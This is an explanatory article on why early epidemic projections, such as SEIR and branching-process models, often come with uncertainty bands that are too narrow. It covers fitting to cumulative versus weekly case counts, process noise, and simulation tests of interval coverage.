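# Forecast uncertainty in early epidemic models: how the choice of model and fitted data changes the spread of projections

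## How an early epidemic projection is made

An epidemic projection is a calculation of how many people an infectious disease will infect over the coming weeks or months. Modellers write down a mathematical model of transmission, adjust it until it agrees with the cases reported so far, and run it forward beyond the last report. Health officials use the result to make decisions such as how many hospital beds to open. Early in an outbreak, the reports cover only a few weeks and are consistent with many different futures, so a careful projection is drawn as a line with a shaded band around it, whose width shows how far the outbreak could stray from the line. That width depends a good deal on whether the model includes chance and whether the modeller fits it to the new cases in each week or to the running total.

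### Two ways to write down one outbreak

Suppose a health ministry receives these (invented) reports over the first eight weeks of an outbreak:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 22 | 30 |
| Running total | 3 | 8 | 12 | 21 | 35 | 46 | 68 | 98 |

Epidemiologists call the number of new cases in each period the incidence, or raw incidence, and the running total the cumulative incidence. The two rows hold the same information, since adding up the weekly counts gives the totals and subtracting each total from the next gives back the weekly counts. On a chart, the weekly counts dip in weeks 3 and 6, while the running total, which can only rise or stay level, follows a fairly smooth upward curve.

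### The transmission model

The workhorse of early outbreak modelling is the SEIR model, which sorts a population of $N$ people into four groups: susceptible ($S$), exposed, meaning infected but not yet infectious ($E$), infectious ($I$), and removed by recovery or death ($R$). In its simplest form, the model is four equations for how fast each group grows or shrinks:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{R_0\gamma S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{R_0\gamma S I}{N} - \alpha E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \alpha E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

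Here $1/\alpha$ is the average time from infection to becoming infectious and $1/\gamma$ the average time a person stays infectious. $R_0$ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The notation is that of King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, who set the two durations at 11.4 and 7 days for Ebola. (They also split the exposed group into three consecutive stages. With a single stage, too many people would become infectious within a day or two of catching the virus.)

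With those durations and an $R_0$ of 1.4, each infectious person infects 1.4/7, or 0.2, people a day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, $S/N$ stays close to 1 and the outbreak grows exponentially, in this case doubling about every five weeks. Growth slows only when a sizeable share of the susceptible people have been infected, or when something outside the equations changes, such as people's behaviour.

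These equations make up a deterministic model: one set of parameters gives exactly one trajectory. Ten infectious people cause two infections today, every time. Real transmission is lumpier than that, and a stochastic model puts the lumpiness in. Temfack and Wyse (2024), in *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling*, write the SEIR model so that the number of people who move between groups in each short time step $\delta t$ is a random draw. In the notation above, the number of new infections is

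$$Y_{SE} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(S,\; 1 - e^{-R_0\gamma I\,\delta t/N}\right)$$

as if every susceptible person tossed a heavily biased coin. Two similar draws move people from exposed to infectious and from infectious to removed. Ten infectious people still cause two infections a day on average, but on roughly one day in seven they cause none, and on about one day in twenty they cause five or more. Two runs with identical parameters can drift far apart, and one of them may die out altogether. The chance variation in transmission itself is process noise. It matters most when cases are few, because a lucky or unlucky fortnight at the start shifts everything that comes after it.

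### From infections to reports

Neither version of the model produces case reports. It produces a number $H$ of people who newly become infectious in a week, which no ministry ever observes. Some patients never reach a clinic, and clinics report unevenly. So the modeller adds an observation model, a rule that turns true infections into reported cases. King and colleagues let the reported count $C$ follow a negative binomial distribution, a standard distribution for irregular counts, with

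$$\text{mean} = \rho H, \qquad \text{variance} = \rho H + k\rho^2H^2$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that a case enters the reports and $k$ is the reporting overdispersion, a measure of how much noisier the reports are than a simple counting process.

With 500 new infections in a week and a reporting probability of 0.2, the expected number of reported cases is 100. If $k$ is zero, the variance is also 100, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is 10 cases. If $k$ is 0.2, the variance rises to 2,100 and the standard deviation to about 46. The second term in the formula grows with the square of $H$, so for $k = 0.2$ the standard deviation never drops below about 45 per cent of the mean, however large the outbreak. In the literature on superspreading, a smaller $k$ usually means more variation, the opposite of its effect here.

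Measurement error is the difference between the number of cases expected under the model and the number reported. The model accounts for under-ascertainment, the failure of reports to include all infections, through the parameter $\rho$.

### Fitting

Fitting the model means searching for the parameter values that make its output best match the reports. Fitting methods differ in how they define the best match.

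Least squares chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the deterministic curve and the data points. The method is quick and needs no explicit observation model, but it implicitly assumes that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same typical size throughout.

Maximum likelihood instead uses the observation model to calculate how probable the actual reports would be under any candidate set of parameters, and picks the set that makes them most probable. *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, an early analysis of the Wuhan outbreak, is a typical example. It combines deterministic equations for the mean number of new cases per day with a Poisson distribution, the count distribution that the negative binomial becomes when $k$ is zero.

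For a stochastic model the same idea runs into trouble, because there is no single curve to compare with the data. One would have to add up the probability of the reports over every course the outbreak might have taken. A particle filter estimates that sum by simulation. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, describe the basic recipe:

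1. Start with a large set of simulated outbreaks, called particles, and run each one forward by one step with its own random draws.
2. Weight each particle by how probable the observation model makes the new report, given that particle's infections. In week 8 of the invented series, with 30 reported cases and $\rho = 0.2$, a particle with 150 new infections gets a large weight and one with 600 gets a much smaller one.
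3. Draw a new set from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights, so that particles near the data multiply and the others disappear. Then go on to the next report.

The product of the average weights from all the steps estimates the likelihood of the parameter values in use. The modeller repeats the calculation for other values and keeps those with the highest estimated likelihood. The particles that remain after the last report are a sample of plausible present states, and the projection can start from them.

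No fitting method can estimate a quantity that the data hold no information about. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. A large population at risk with a small share of infections reported produces the same curve of cases as a small population with a large share reported, so modellers cannot tell the two apart from case counts alone. They have to fix such quantities from outside evidence or try a range of values.

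### Intervals, envelopes and coverage

Papers on outbreaks use several kinds of range that are easy to confuse. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown parameter such as $R_0$, while a prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as next month's reported cases. The prediction interval is generally wider in relative terms, because next month's count would be uncertain even if the modeller knew $R_0$ exactly.

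*Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China* describes a set of forecasts from February 2020. The modellers used least squares to fit curves to about three weeks of daily new cases. They then generated 200 artificial data sets by adding Poisson noise to the best-fitting curve, and refitted the model to each. The spread of the 200 refitted values gave a 95 per cent confidence interval for each parameter. From each refit they simulated 30 noisy continuations over the next ten days, and they used the resulting 6,000 curves to calculate the prediction intervals.

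The shaded band on a chart is usually a simulation envelope, which shows the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the simulated values at each date. Because the range is calculated separately for each date, a single simulated outbreak can leave the band one week and return the next, and the upper edge is generally not the path of any one simulation. An envelope works as a prediction interval only to the extent that the simulations include everything that could make the real count differ from the projection.

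Modellers can test their intervals by coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For 95 per cent intervals, coverage should be 95 per cent, so if a modeller's intervals for $R_0$ contain the true value in only half of all trials, they are too narrow. Modellers can check coverage for parameters directly only with simulated outbreaks, where the true value is known. For predictions, they can wait and count how many intervals contain the observed value. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, cite the forecasters' rule that prediction intervals should be as narrow as possible, provided the forecasts agree statistically with what happens.

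### Where the spread comes from

The future can differ from the central line for four reasons. The parameters may be off, because a short data series is too little to estimate them precisely. Measurement error makes reports scatter around the true number of infections. Process noise is randomness in transmission itself, so the same parameters can produce different epidemics. Finally, the structure of the model may be wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, the equations may assume that everyone mixes together when people actually mix within villages and households.

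What a band can include depends on the type of model:

| Source of spread | Deterministic model | Stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Yes, by running many parameter sets | Yes, by running many parameter sets |
| Measurement error | Yes, with an observation model | Yes, with an observation model |
| Process noise | No | Yes |
| Wrong model structure | No | Not directly; process noise can absorb some of it |

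"Yes" here means that the modeller can include the source, though many published bands leave out at least one. The last row is harder to deal with because a band comes from simulations of a model, all of which use the same structure. King and colleagues point out that process noise can partly compensate for a wrong structure. Outbreaks simulated from the fitted model may then look rougher or smoother than the real one, which is a clue to the error. Without that clue, the modeller has to try several structures and see how much the projections differ. Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2024) treat misspecification as a reality for models at every level of complexity, even detailed ones, in *Informing policy via dynamic models*, a re-examination of models of cholera in Haiti.

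Deterministic models can give wide bands, although the table may suggest otherwise. Brouwer and colleagues fitted a deterministic model to six weeks of COVID-19 data from Michigan, up to 5 April 2021. They drew 500 combinations of values for the quantities that the data could not determine, such as the length of the infectious period and the share of people infectious at the start. They then estimated the remaining parameters for each combination and discarded those that fitted badly. Four weeks ahead, the median was 14,200 reported cases a day, and parameter uncertainty alone produced a 95 per cent band from 4,600 to 30,700.

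### Forecasts and scenario projections

Brouwer and colleagues described the Michigan band as a scenario projection, meaning a statement of what would happen if transmission stayed as it was, rather than a forecast of what will happen. They also ran the model with transmission 25 per cent higher, which gave a median of 21,900 cases a day, and 25 per cent lower, which gave 7,400. Looking back, they found that a scenario with a 45 per cent cut in transmission was consistent with the cases, hospital admissions and deaths that followed.

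A forecast is wrong if it doesn't match the outcome. A scenario projection can also miss because its assumed conditions didn't hold, perhaps because people read the projection and acted on it, so the outcome alone is a poor test of the model behind it. Agencies often use scenario projections in the early weeks of an epidemic, when policy is undecided. For example, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of patients who enter isolation. The band around a scenario projection must still account for uncertainty in everything except the stated conditions.

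### Why modellers have often fitted running totals

Any of these fitting methods can be used with either row of the table of case reports. Modellers have often chosen the running total, partly because health agencies publish it. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gave 6,757 confirmed cases as of 7 September, and the next WHO report gave 7,890 as of 23 September. Subtracting gives 1,133 new cases over sixteen days, not a weekly count. Some trackers publish both numbers. Global.health (2026) listed 418 new confirmed cases in the country and a total of 2,344 in its table for 18 July. A missed report also causes less trouble in a running total, because the next total includes the missing cases.

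Cumulative data are also attractive because they are smooth. A model curve fitted to them tends to pass close to every point, as in *An Optimal Cost Effectiveness Study on Zimbabwe Cholera Seasonal Data from 2008–2011*, which fitted a cholera model to cumulative cases and deaths in each province.

The cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010 shows how differently a model can fit cumulative and new cases. The health ministry's data included both, with new cases calculated by subtracting the previous report from the latest one. *Modeling the Influence of Environment and Intervention on Cholera in Haiti* (Tennenbaum, Freitag and Roudenko, 2014) used weekly new cases to set the time lags between rainfall or tides and infection, then fitted the remaining parameters to cumulative cases by least squares. For the Ouest region, which includes the capital, the model with rainfall and tides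 had an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that the model reproduces, of 0.998 for cumulative cases and 0.476 for weekly new cases.

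## The mathematics of intervals that are too narrow

The two values of $R^2$ for the Ouest region came from the same model, parameters and outbreak. Much of the gap between them comes from adding up the weekly counts, and it would appear for almost any model that gets the overall rise about right. Adding up the counts also makes the band around a projection too narrow, because it correlates their errors and ordinary fitting methods ignore that correlation. Exponential growth then multiplies any resulting mistake. A deterministic model also leaves out chance variation in transmission, even when fitted to weekly counts.

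### Errors in a running total

Suppose that $H_t$ people fall ill in week $t$ and the ministry reports $C_t = H_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are independent from week to week, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. King and colleagues use this set-up in an appendix to locate the problem. After $t$ weeks the running total is off by

$$e_t = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

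An overcount of ten cases in week 3 is still there in week 4, in week 12 and in every later total. The errors in two totals, for weeks $s$ and $t$, have the weekly errors up to the earlier week in common and nothing else, so

$$\text{Cov}(e_s, e_t) = \sigma^2 \min(s,t), \qquad \text{Corr}(e_s, e_t) = \sqrt{\frac{\min(s,t)}{\max(s,t)}}$$

The correlation between the errors in weeks 10 and 12 is $\sqrt{10/12}$, or about 0.91. Week 12 therefore adds little information once the error in week 10 is known, but least squares treats the two errors as independent.

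The damage is easiest to calculate when incidence is constant. Let there be $\mu$ new cases every week for 12 weeks, so that the true running total climbs along the straight line $\mu t$. The modeller estimates $\mu$ by fitting a line through the origin to the reported totals $y_t$. Least squares gives

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum t\,y_t}{\sum t^2} = \mu + \frac{\sum t\,e_t}{650}$$

because the squares of the numbers from 1 to 12 add up to 650. Each weekly error $\varepsilon_s$ enters every total from week $s$ onwards, so its weight in the last sum is $s + (s+1) + \dots + 12$. That is 78 for the first week's error and 12 for the last week's. The squares of the twelve weights add up to 40,690, and the true standard error of the slope is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{40{,}690}/650$, or about $0.31\sigma$.

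The textbook formula for the standard error instead divides the typical distance of the points from the fitted line by $\sqrt{650}$. On average the squared distances add up to $(78 - 40{,}690/650)\,\sigma^2 = 15.4\sigma^2$. Dividing by 11 (twelve points less one estimated parameter) and taking the square root gives a typical distance of $1.18\sigma$, so the standard error comes out at about $0.046\sigma$, which is between six and seven times too small. A nominal 95 per cent interval then extends only about a third of a true standard error to either side of the estimate, and it contains the true $\mu$ about a quarter of the time.

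The modeller could instead have averaged the twelve weekly counts. The standard error of that average is $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or $0.29\sigma$, and the textbook formula estimates it correctly. With 50 cases a week and a $\sigma$ of 10, the weekly counts give an estimate of roughly 50 plus or minus 6, while the running totals from the same reports give roughly 50 plus or minus 1.

The two estimates are almost equally good, since 0.31 is only slightly worse than 0.29. Fitting the running total barely harms the central line of a projection. Nearly all the harm is to the stated precision, so it is hard to notice.

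### Why the fit looks good

In the same example, the squares of the true errors in the twelve totals add up to $78\sigma^2$ on average, but the squared distances from the fitted line add up to only $15.4\sigma^2$. Fitting the line hides 80 per cent of the squared error because neighbouring totals err in the same direction, which looks just like a slightly different slope. With $\sigma$ at 10, the total in week 12 is typically off by about 35 cases, but the points scatter around the fitted line by only about 12, too little to notice on a chart that climbs to 600.

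The estimated noise shrinks for a related reason. When counts are large, the reporting overdispersion $k$ is roughly the square of the relative error in a single report. In a running total, past errors partly cancel while the total keeps growing. If incidence grows by a factor $g$ each week, the squared relative error of the total settles at

$$k\,\frac{g-1}{g+1}$$

For an outbreak that doubles every five weeks, $g$ is about 1.15 and the fraction is about 0.07. A true $k$ of 0.2 would be estimated as 0.014, even before accounting for any variation the fitted curve absorbs. Real data show a similar drop. When King and colleagues fitted their deterministic model to Ebola reports from Guinea in 2014, they estimated $k$ at 0.37 from the weekly counts and at 0.024 from the running totals. For Liberia the two values were 0.23 and 0.02. Future reports simulated with the smaller value will fall too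 close to the central line.

King and colleagues also point out that the assumptions are clearly wrong, because independent errors in the totals would sometimes make simulated totals fall from one week to the next, and a running total of reported cases cannot fall.

Fitting to weekly counts avoids overly narrow intervals only if the observation model allows for enough noise. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* re-analyses outbreaks of influenza, COVID-19 and Ebola under two noise assumptions. (The effective reproductive number is the average number of people a case infects under current conditions.) The Poisson distribution fixes the ratio of variance to mean at 1, while the quasi-Poisson approach estimates it from the data. The point estimates are identical by construction, but the Poisson intervals are much narrower, and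 for influenza and COVID-19 they are too thin to see beside the estimate. In the earlier example of a week with 100 expected reports and a variance of 2,100, a Poisson assumption understates the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6. This error is nearly as large as the one caused by fitting to the running total.

### How growth magnifies the error

While an outbreak grows exponentially at a rate $r$ per week, the expected number of cases $h$ weeks ahead is the present number times $e^{rh}$. An error of $\delta$ in the estimate of $r$ multiplies the projection by $e^{\delta h}$. If the estimate has a standard error of $s$, the 95 per cent band runs from $e^{-1.96sh}$ to $e^{1.96sh}$ times the central projection.

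If the central projection is 1,000 cases eight weeks ahead, a standard error of 0.03 gives a band from about 625 to 1,600 cases, and a standard error of 0.0045 gives one from about 930 to 1,073. These standard errors have the same ratio as those in the constant-incidence example, so the narrow band is roughly what a modeller would publish after treating correlated totals as independent data. If 1,600 cases then arrived, a health service that had prepared for the top of the narrow band would be short by a third, even though the wider band, which allows for the correlation, included that number.

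The wider interval extends 600 cases above the central projection but only 375 below, because an error in the growth rate multiplies the projection instead of adding to it. The interval also grows quickly with the forecast horizon. With the same standard error of 0.03 and a central projection of 1,000, it would run from 790 to 1,265 at four weeks and from 390 to 2,560 at sixteen. These intervals assume that the current number of cases is known and the growth rate is constant, so real projections are even less certain.

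These differences are easy to overlook in a table of parameters. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives the link for an SEIR model with a single exposed stage, which in the notation used earlier is

$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{r}{\alpha}\right)\left(1 + \frac{r}{\gamma}\right)$$

With the Ebola durations of 11.4 and 7 days, a growth rate of 0.14 per week corresponds to an $R_0$ of 1.4. The standard error of 0.03 gives an interval for $R_0$ from 1.22 to 1.59, and the standard error of 0.0045 gives one from 1.37 to 1.43. The wider interval looks reasonably precise, and the narrower one only somewhat better, but after eight weeks the projections from the two ends of the wider interval differ by a factor of 2.6.

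### The luck of transmission

In the models so far, the outbreak follows its curve exactly and only the reports are noisy. The branching process is the simplest model in which transmission itself is random. An outbreak starts with $Z$ cases. Each case independently infects a random number of people, with mean $R$ and variance $v$, and those people do the same in the next generation. The offspring variance $v$ measures how much the number of people infected varies from case to case.

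If $Z_n$ is the number of cases in generation $n$, then

$$\text{Var}(Z_{n+1}) = v\,\text{E}(Z_n) + R^2\,\text{Var}(Z_n)$$

The term with $v$ is new luck, added by the people who are infectious now. The term with $R^2$ is old luck: if chance has already made the outbreak too large, the extra cases go on to infect others. The expected number of cases in generation $n$ is $ZR^n$. Dividing the equation by the square of the mean gives the squared coefficient of variation, that is, the square of the standard deviation as a share of the mean:

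$$\text{CV}^2_{n+1} = \text{CV}^2_n + \frac{v}{Z R^{\,n+2}}$$

Each generation adds less than the one before, by a factor of $R$, because there are more people for the luck to average out over. When $R$ is above 1 the additions sum to

$$\text{CV}^2_\infty = \frac{v}{Z\,R(R-1)}$$

If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, $v$ equals $R$, so the long-run value for an $R$ of 1.4 is $2.5/Z$. Superspreading, where a few cases cause most of the infections, raises $v$. *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model* gives the usual formula, $v = R_0(1 + R_0/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the dispersion factor that the superspreading literature calls $k$. For the same $R$, a $\kappa$ of 0.2 gives $v = 11.2$ and a long-run value of $20/Z$. At that $\kappa$, about two-thirds of cases infect nobody, compared with a quarter under the Poisson distribution.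 According to *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*, the virus that causes COVID-19 has a strongly uneven offspring distribution, comparable to that of the first SARS virus.

The number of cases at the start makes an enormous difference. The long-run standard deviation, as a share of the mean, is:

| Starting cases | Poisson offspring ($v = 1.4$) | Strong superspreading ($v = 11.2$) |
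|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 141% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 14% |

With the Ebola durations, the squared value reaches nearly two-thirds of its long-run level after three generations, or about eight weeks. A standard deviation of 141 per cent can't describe a symmetrical band, because the number of cases can't fall below zero. About a third of such outbreaks die out on their own, and a few become very large. With Poisson offspring, fewer than one in a thousand outbreaks that start from ten cases die out.

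The $R-1$ in the denominator makes the long-run value larger when $R$ is close to 1. With Poisson offspring, it is $1/Z$ for an $R$ of 2 but $10/Z$ for an $R$ of 1.1. An outbreak that is barely growing stays small for longer, so chance has a large effect on its growth for longer.

Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, extended this calculation to continuous time, letting infectiousness vary over the course of an infection and transmission vary by date. Their variance formula has one part for the length of the infectious period, one for the offspring distribution, and one for uncertainty passed down from earlier cases. In their worked example, a two-wave epidemic with Poisson offspring and exactly known parameters, the third part soon becomes the largest. The second wave is smaller than the first on average but has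 a larger variance. They also proved that, once a third generation of infections is possible, the variance of the number of people infected at a given time exceeds the mean even when the offspring distribution is Poisson. Uncertainty can therefore be wide without superspreading, though superspreading widens it further.

How much this adds to a real forecast depends on where the forecast starts. Penn and colleagues estimated transmission during the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, then simulated the outbreak again from its first case. At the upper end of the estimated transmission rates, it could have died out or grown to more than six times its actual size. They also reran the early COVID-19 epidemic in the United Kingdom from its beginning, simulating 31 January to 16 March 2020 with an $R_0$ between 2 and 4, and found that there could have been more than four times as many deaths as there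 were. When they forecast the SARS outbreak from day 60, after its noisiest part was over and with the cases up to that day known, the full uncertainty was only 1.3 times as wide as the uncertainty from parameters alone, and the narrower forecast contained the outcome. The support for the paper's warning that ordinary forecasts greatly understate the risk therefore comes more from the reruns than from the forecast.

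Penn and colleagues also concede that their model's intervals can be too wide, because it assumes that everyone mixes with everyone, whereas real contact networks limit how far an infection can spread. Cultural and behavioural influences that the model leaves out could add randomness and so widen the true spread of outcomes.

### Luck that does not average out

The variance formula assumes that cases are independent, but a holiday, a strike at the clinics or a week of heavy rain can raise or lower everybody's transmission at once. If these shared shocks typically change transmission by 10 per cent in each generation, they add a term to the variance that is proportional to the square of the number of cases. Dividing by the squared mean cancels the number of cases, so each generation adds about 0.01 to the squared coefficient of variation. After five generations, the shocks alone produce a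 standard deviation of about 23 per cent of the mean, whether the outbreak began with ten cases or a million.

Chance differences between individuals largely average out when there are many cases, but shocks that affect everyone at once do not. *Fast estimation of time-varying infectious disease transmission rates* distinguishes the two in its simulated epidemics, calling the first demographic stochasticity and the second environmental stochasticity. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) models an intermediate case, in which infectiousness is correlated along chains of transmission, for example because people who meet many others tend to infect people like themselves. A person is more likely to have caught the infection from someone who infects many, so if those they infect tend to be highly infectious too, new cases are more infectious than average and the outbreak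 grows faster than it would if infectiousness were independent between cases.

A model can therefore be stochastic and still give a band that is too narrow. The random draws in the SEIR model described earlier represent only individual chance. They matter a great deal at ten cases, but add about 5 per cent at a thousand cases with Poisson offspring. The band will then hardly differ from a deterministic model's unless the modeller also lets the transmission rate vary.

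Process noise also widens the interval for $R_0$, because the growth seen in the data is partly due to chance. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola*, measured this effect by simulating 10,000 outbreaks for each set of parameters. They began measuring once an outbreak had passed 50 cases and assumed that every case was reported, so the data contained no measurement error. They then worked out which true growth rates could plausibly have produced a given observed rate. An outbreak that appears to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 20 days is compatible with a true figure of 16.6 to 27.9 days, and with an $R_0$ of 1.80 to 2.45. After eight weeks, case counts projected from the two ends of that range differ by nearly a factor of four.

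A deterministic model does not represent this luck, so the fitting method treats it as measurement error. Ma explains why that fails even with weekly counts. Errors in counting may well be independent from week to week, but if transmission happens to be low one week, fewer people are infectious the next, and all the later counts fall below the curve. When Ma fitted a logistic growth curve to simulated weekly cases in this way, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true growth rate only 43 per cent of the time.

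### The case for running totals

Defenders of running totals can rightly argue that the totals hold the same information as the weekly counts, so a correct analysis must give the same answer for both. In the 12-week example, a modeller who supplies the covariance $\sigma^2\min(s,t)$ to the fitting method estimates $\mu$ as the last total divided by 12. This is the average of the weekly counts, and it has the correct standard error of $0.29\sigma$. With the correct covariance, the smoothness of the cumulative curve does not make the estimate more precise.

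Taylor and colleagues found another way to use totals safely. They looked only at how much the fitted growth varied across simulated outbreaks with the same parameters, and ignored how closely a curve fits any one outbreak. For a true growth time of 20 days, 95 per cent of the fits to running totals lay between 17.0 and 30.1 days, and 95 per cent of the fits to new cases between 16.6 and 28.5, so the two ranges are about equally wide. Applied to running totals from Guinea up to 7 September 2014, the method gave an $R_0$ of 1.24, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.42. An early deterministic fit that they cite had given 1.51, with an interval from 1.50 to 1.52. The two analyses also differ in their data and assumptions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to process noise. Running totals are dangerous when analysts infer precision from the quality of a single fit, as standard software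 does.

*Temporal patterns and geographic heterogeneity of Zika virus (ZIKV) outbreaks* defends fitting cumulative data on more practical grounds. Early case data suffer from delays, gaps and later corrections, and a running total smooths some of this out. Cumulative data also gave a slightly higher adjusted $R^2$ for French Polynesia and Colombia, but summing the counts would raise it anyway, so this doesn't justify the choice. The paper also replies to critics that it only compares $R_0$ between countries. That is reasonable for ranking the estimates, but judging whether two countries differ by more than chance requires the intervals.

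Suppose that clinics report every case eventually, but often a week late, so that each gap in the running total soon closes. In the extreme case, the errors in the running totals are independent, while the errors in neighbouring weekly counts have a correlation of minus 0.5. An analysis of weekly counts that ignores this correlation will put too wide an interval around their average. If late reporting were the only problem, running totals would therefore be the better choice. But real outbreaks also have cases that are never reported, which leave a permanent gap in the total, and process noise, which carries forward in either series.

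Missing and irregular reports are a weaker reason to fit cumulative totals than they seem. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO updated its totals every two to nine days. Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez, in *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* (2014), divided the new cases between two updates by the number of days between them. The same calculation gives about 71 cases a day for the 1,133 cases between WHO's two September 2026 totals for Congo. An even better method is to have the model predict the undivided count for each interval, so that a missed report only makes one interval longer. This is better than fitting daily averages because an average over nine days is steadier than one over two and should carry more weight.

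Some forecasting methods need daily counts, which a modeller can reconstruct from coarser data. *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data* describes an algorithm that first spreads each week's cases evenly over seven days and estimates the reproduction number from the result. It then converts that number into a growth rate, spreads the cases again along a curve with that growth rate, and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. The daily counts always add up to the reported weekly total.

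In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how well reconstructing daily counts from weekly totals works for forecasting. They chose 13 US states that reported cases mostly daily from March 2020 to February 2022, added the daily counts into weekly totals, and reconstructed daily counts from those totals. They then forecast the following 28 days from both the real and the reconstructed series. They scored each forecast by how far its whole spread of simulated outcomes lay from the weekly cases that followed. Across all the states, the two sets of scores were nearly the same.

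The exception was the period from March to May 2020, when forecasts from the real daily reports did slightly better than those from reconstructed counts, though both did badly. Unfortunately, reconstruction would be most useful in those early weeks. Nash and colleagues advise using real daily counts at that stage. They also warn that their bands may be too narrow, since they assumed Poisson noise and treated a single reconstruction as if it were the data. Still, the test shows that a forecaster without daily reports has an alternative to fitting the running total.

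### The case for deterministic models

Individual chance becomes negligible in a large outbreak, as the table above shows. Measurement error can also be so large that process noise hardly matters. Ma's example is the 1918 influenza pandemic, where modellers have to work from deaths. Only about 2 per cent of cases died, so a death count is like a case count with 98 per cent of the cases missing, and Ma considers it appropriate to ignore process noise there. This argument is sound for individual chance, but it does not cover shared shocks, which are as large for a million cases as for ten. A deterministic projection of a big epidemic therefore still needs some allowance for changes in transmission.

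A modeller can also try to make up for missing process noise by adding measurement noise, and Ma suggests using a negative binomial observation model to do this. Li, Dushoff and Bolker (2018), in *Fitting mechanistic epidemic models to data*, tested the idea on simulated epidemics that had extra variation in both transmission and reporting. Models with no extra variation gave over-confident results, but models with negative binomial noise in the reports alone did fairly well, both for $R_0$ and for short-term forecasts. This is probably the best evidence that a simple model can be good enough, but it doesn't support deterministic models because, as Li and colleagues point out, even the simplest models in the comparison drew new infections at random. Reporting noise is also drawn independently each week, so it can widen a band but cannot make simulated outbreaks diverge steadily from one another.

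The remaining issue is speed, since a deterministic model needs one run for each set of parameters and a particle filter needs thousands. In 2015 King and colleagues needed about 3.6 hours on a cluster of 100 processors for all their stochastic fits. That was practical for a weekly report, though not everyone who might write one has such a cluster. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (Boudreau and St-Onge, 2026) avoids simulation altogether. A probability generating function is a power series whose coefficients are the probabilities of having 0, 1, 2 or more cases. For a branching process, inserting one such function into another gives the function for the next time step. The paper uses these functions to calculate the means of the weekly counts and the covariances between them, so the likelihood includes the dependence between weeks.

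On a single Apple M1 Max processor, the method estimated the reproduction number from four weeks of simulated cases in about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 3.5 minutes for a standard simulation-based method. Its prediction intervals had almost exactly the right coverage in 1,000 simulated outbreaks, but these came from the same kind of model as the forecasts, so the model was not misspecified. The method works less well for very low daily counts, and it ignores the decline in the number of susceptible people. In a test with the population of California, ignoring this decline made a difference of less than 5 per cent for the first 91 days, which is longer than most early projections run.

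## Simulation experiments in which the true answer is known

The true value of $R_0$ in a real outbreak remains unknown even after the outbreak ends, so nobody can check whether an interval contained it. A later value based on fuller data is still an estimate, usually from a similar model.

To measure coverage, modellers pick a value of $R_0$, simulate an outbreak and its case reports, fit the model to those reports as if they were real, and check whether the interval contains the value they picked. They repeat this several hundred times with new random draws. With 500 repeats, the coverage estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points.

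### Running totals put to the test

King and colleagues used this approach to measure the harm done by fitting a deterministic model to running totals. They simulated outbreaks with the stochastic version of their SEIR model in a population the size of Guinea's (10.6 million). Each outbreak began with 10 infected people and ran for 39 weeks with an $R_0$ of 1.4. Each case had a 0.2 probability of being reported, so at the start only about one case a week would be reported. With these values, the average simulated outbreak looked like the real one in Guinea, which grew slowly at first and then faster.

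King and colleagues simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three values of the reporting overdispersion $k$ (0, 0.2 and 0.5). When $k$ is 0.5, the standard deviation of a large weekly count is about 71 per cent of its mean.

They then fitted the deterministic version of the model to each of the 1,500 series twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the running totals. Both fits used maximum likelihood with a negative binomial observation model to estimate $R_0$, the reporting probability and $k$. They fixed the other parameters, including the durations of infection, at their true values.

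For each fit they also calculated a 99 per cent profile-likelihood interval for $R_0$. This method tries many values of $R_0$ and maximizes the likelihood over the remaining parameters at each one. The interval contains every value of $R_0$ whose maximized log-likelihood is within about 3.3 of the highest.

Individual estimates of $R_0$ were often well off, but on average they were about right with either kind of data. This is expected because weekly counts and running totals grow at the same exponential rate early in an outbreak, and $R_0$ determines that rate. Fits to weekly counts also recovered the true noise parameter $k$, while fits to running totals gave values that were far too low. The nominal 99 per cent intervals from running totals were also much narrower and contained the true $R_0$ only about 25 per cent of the time.

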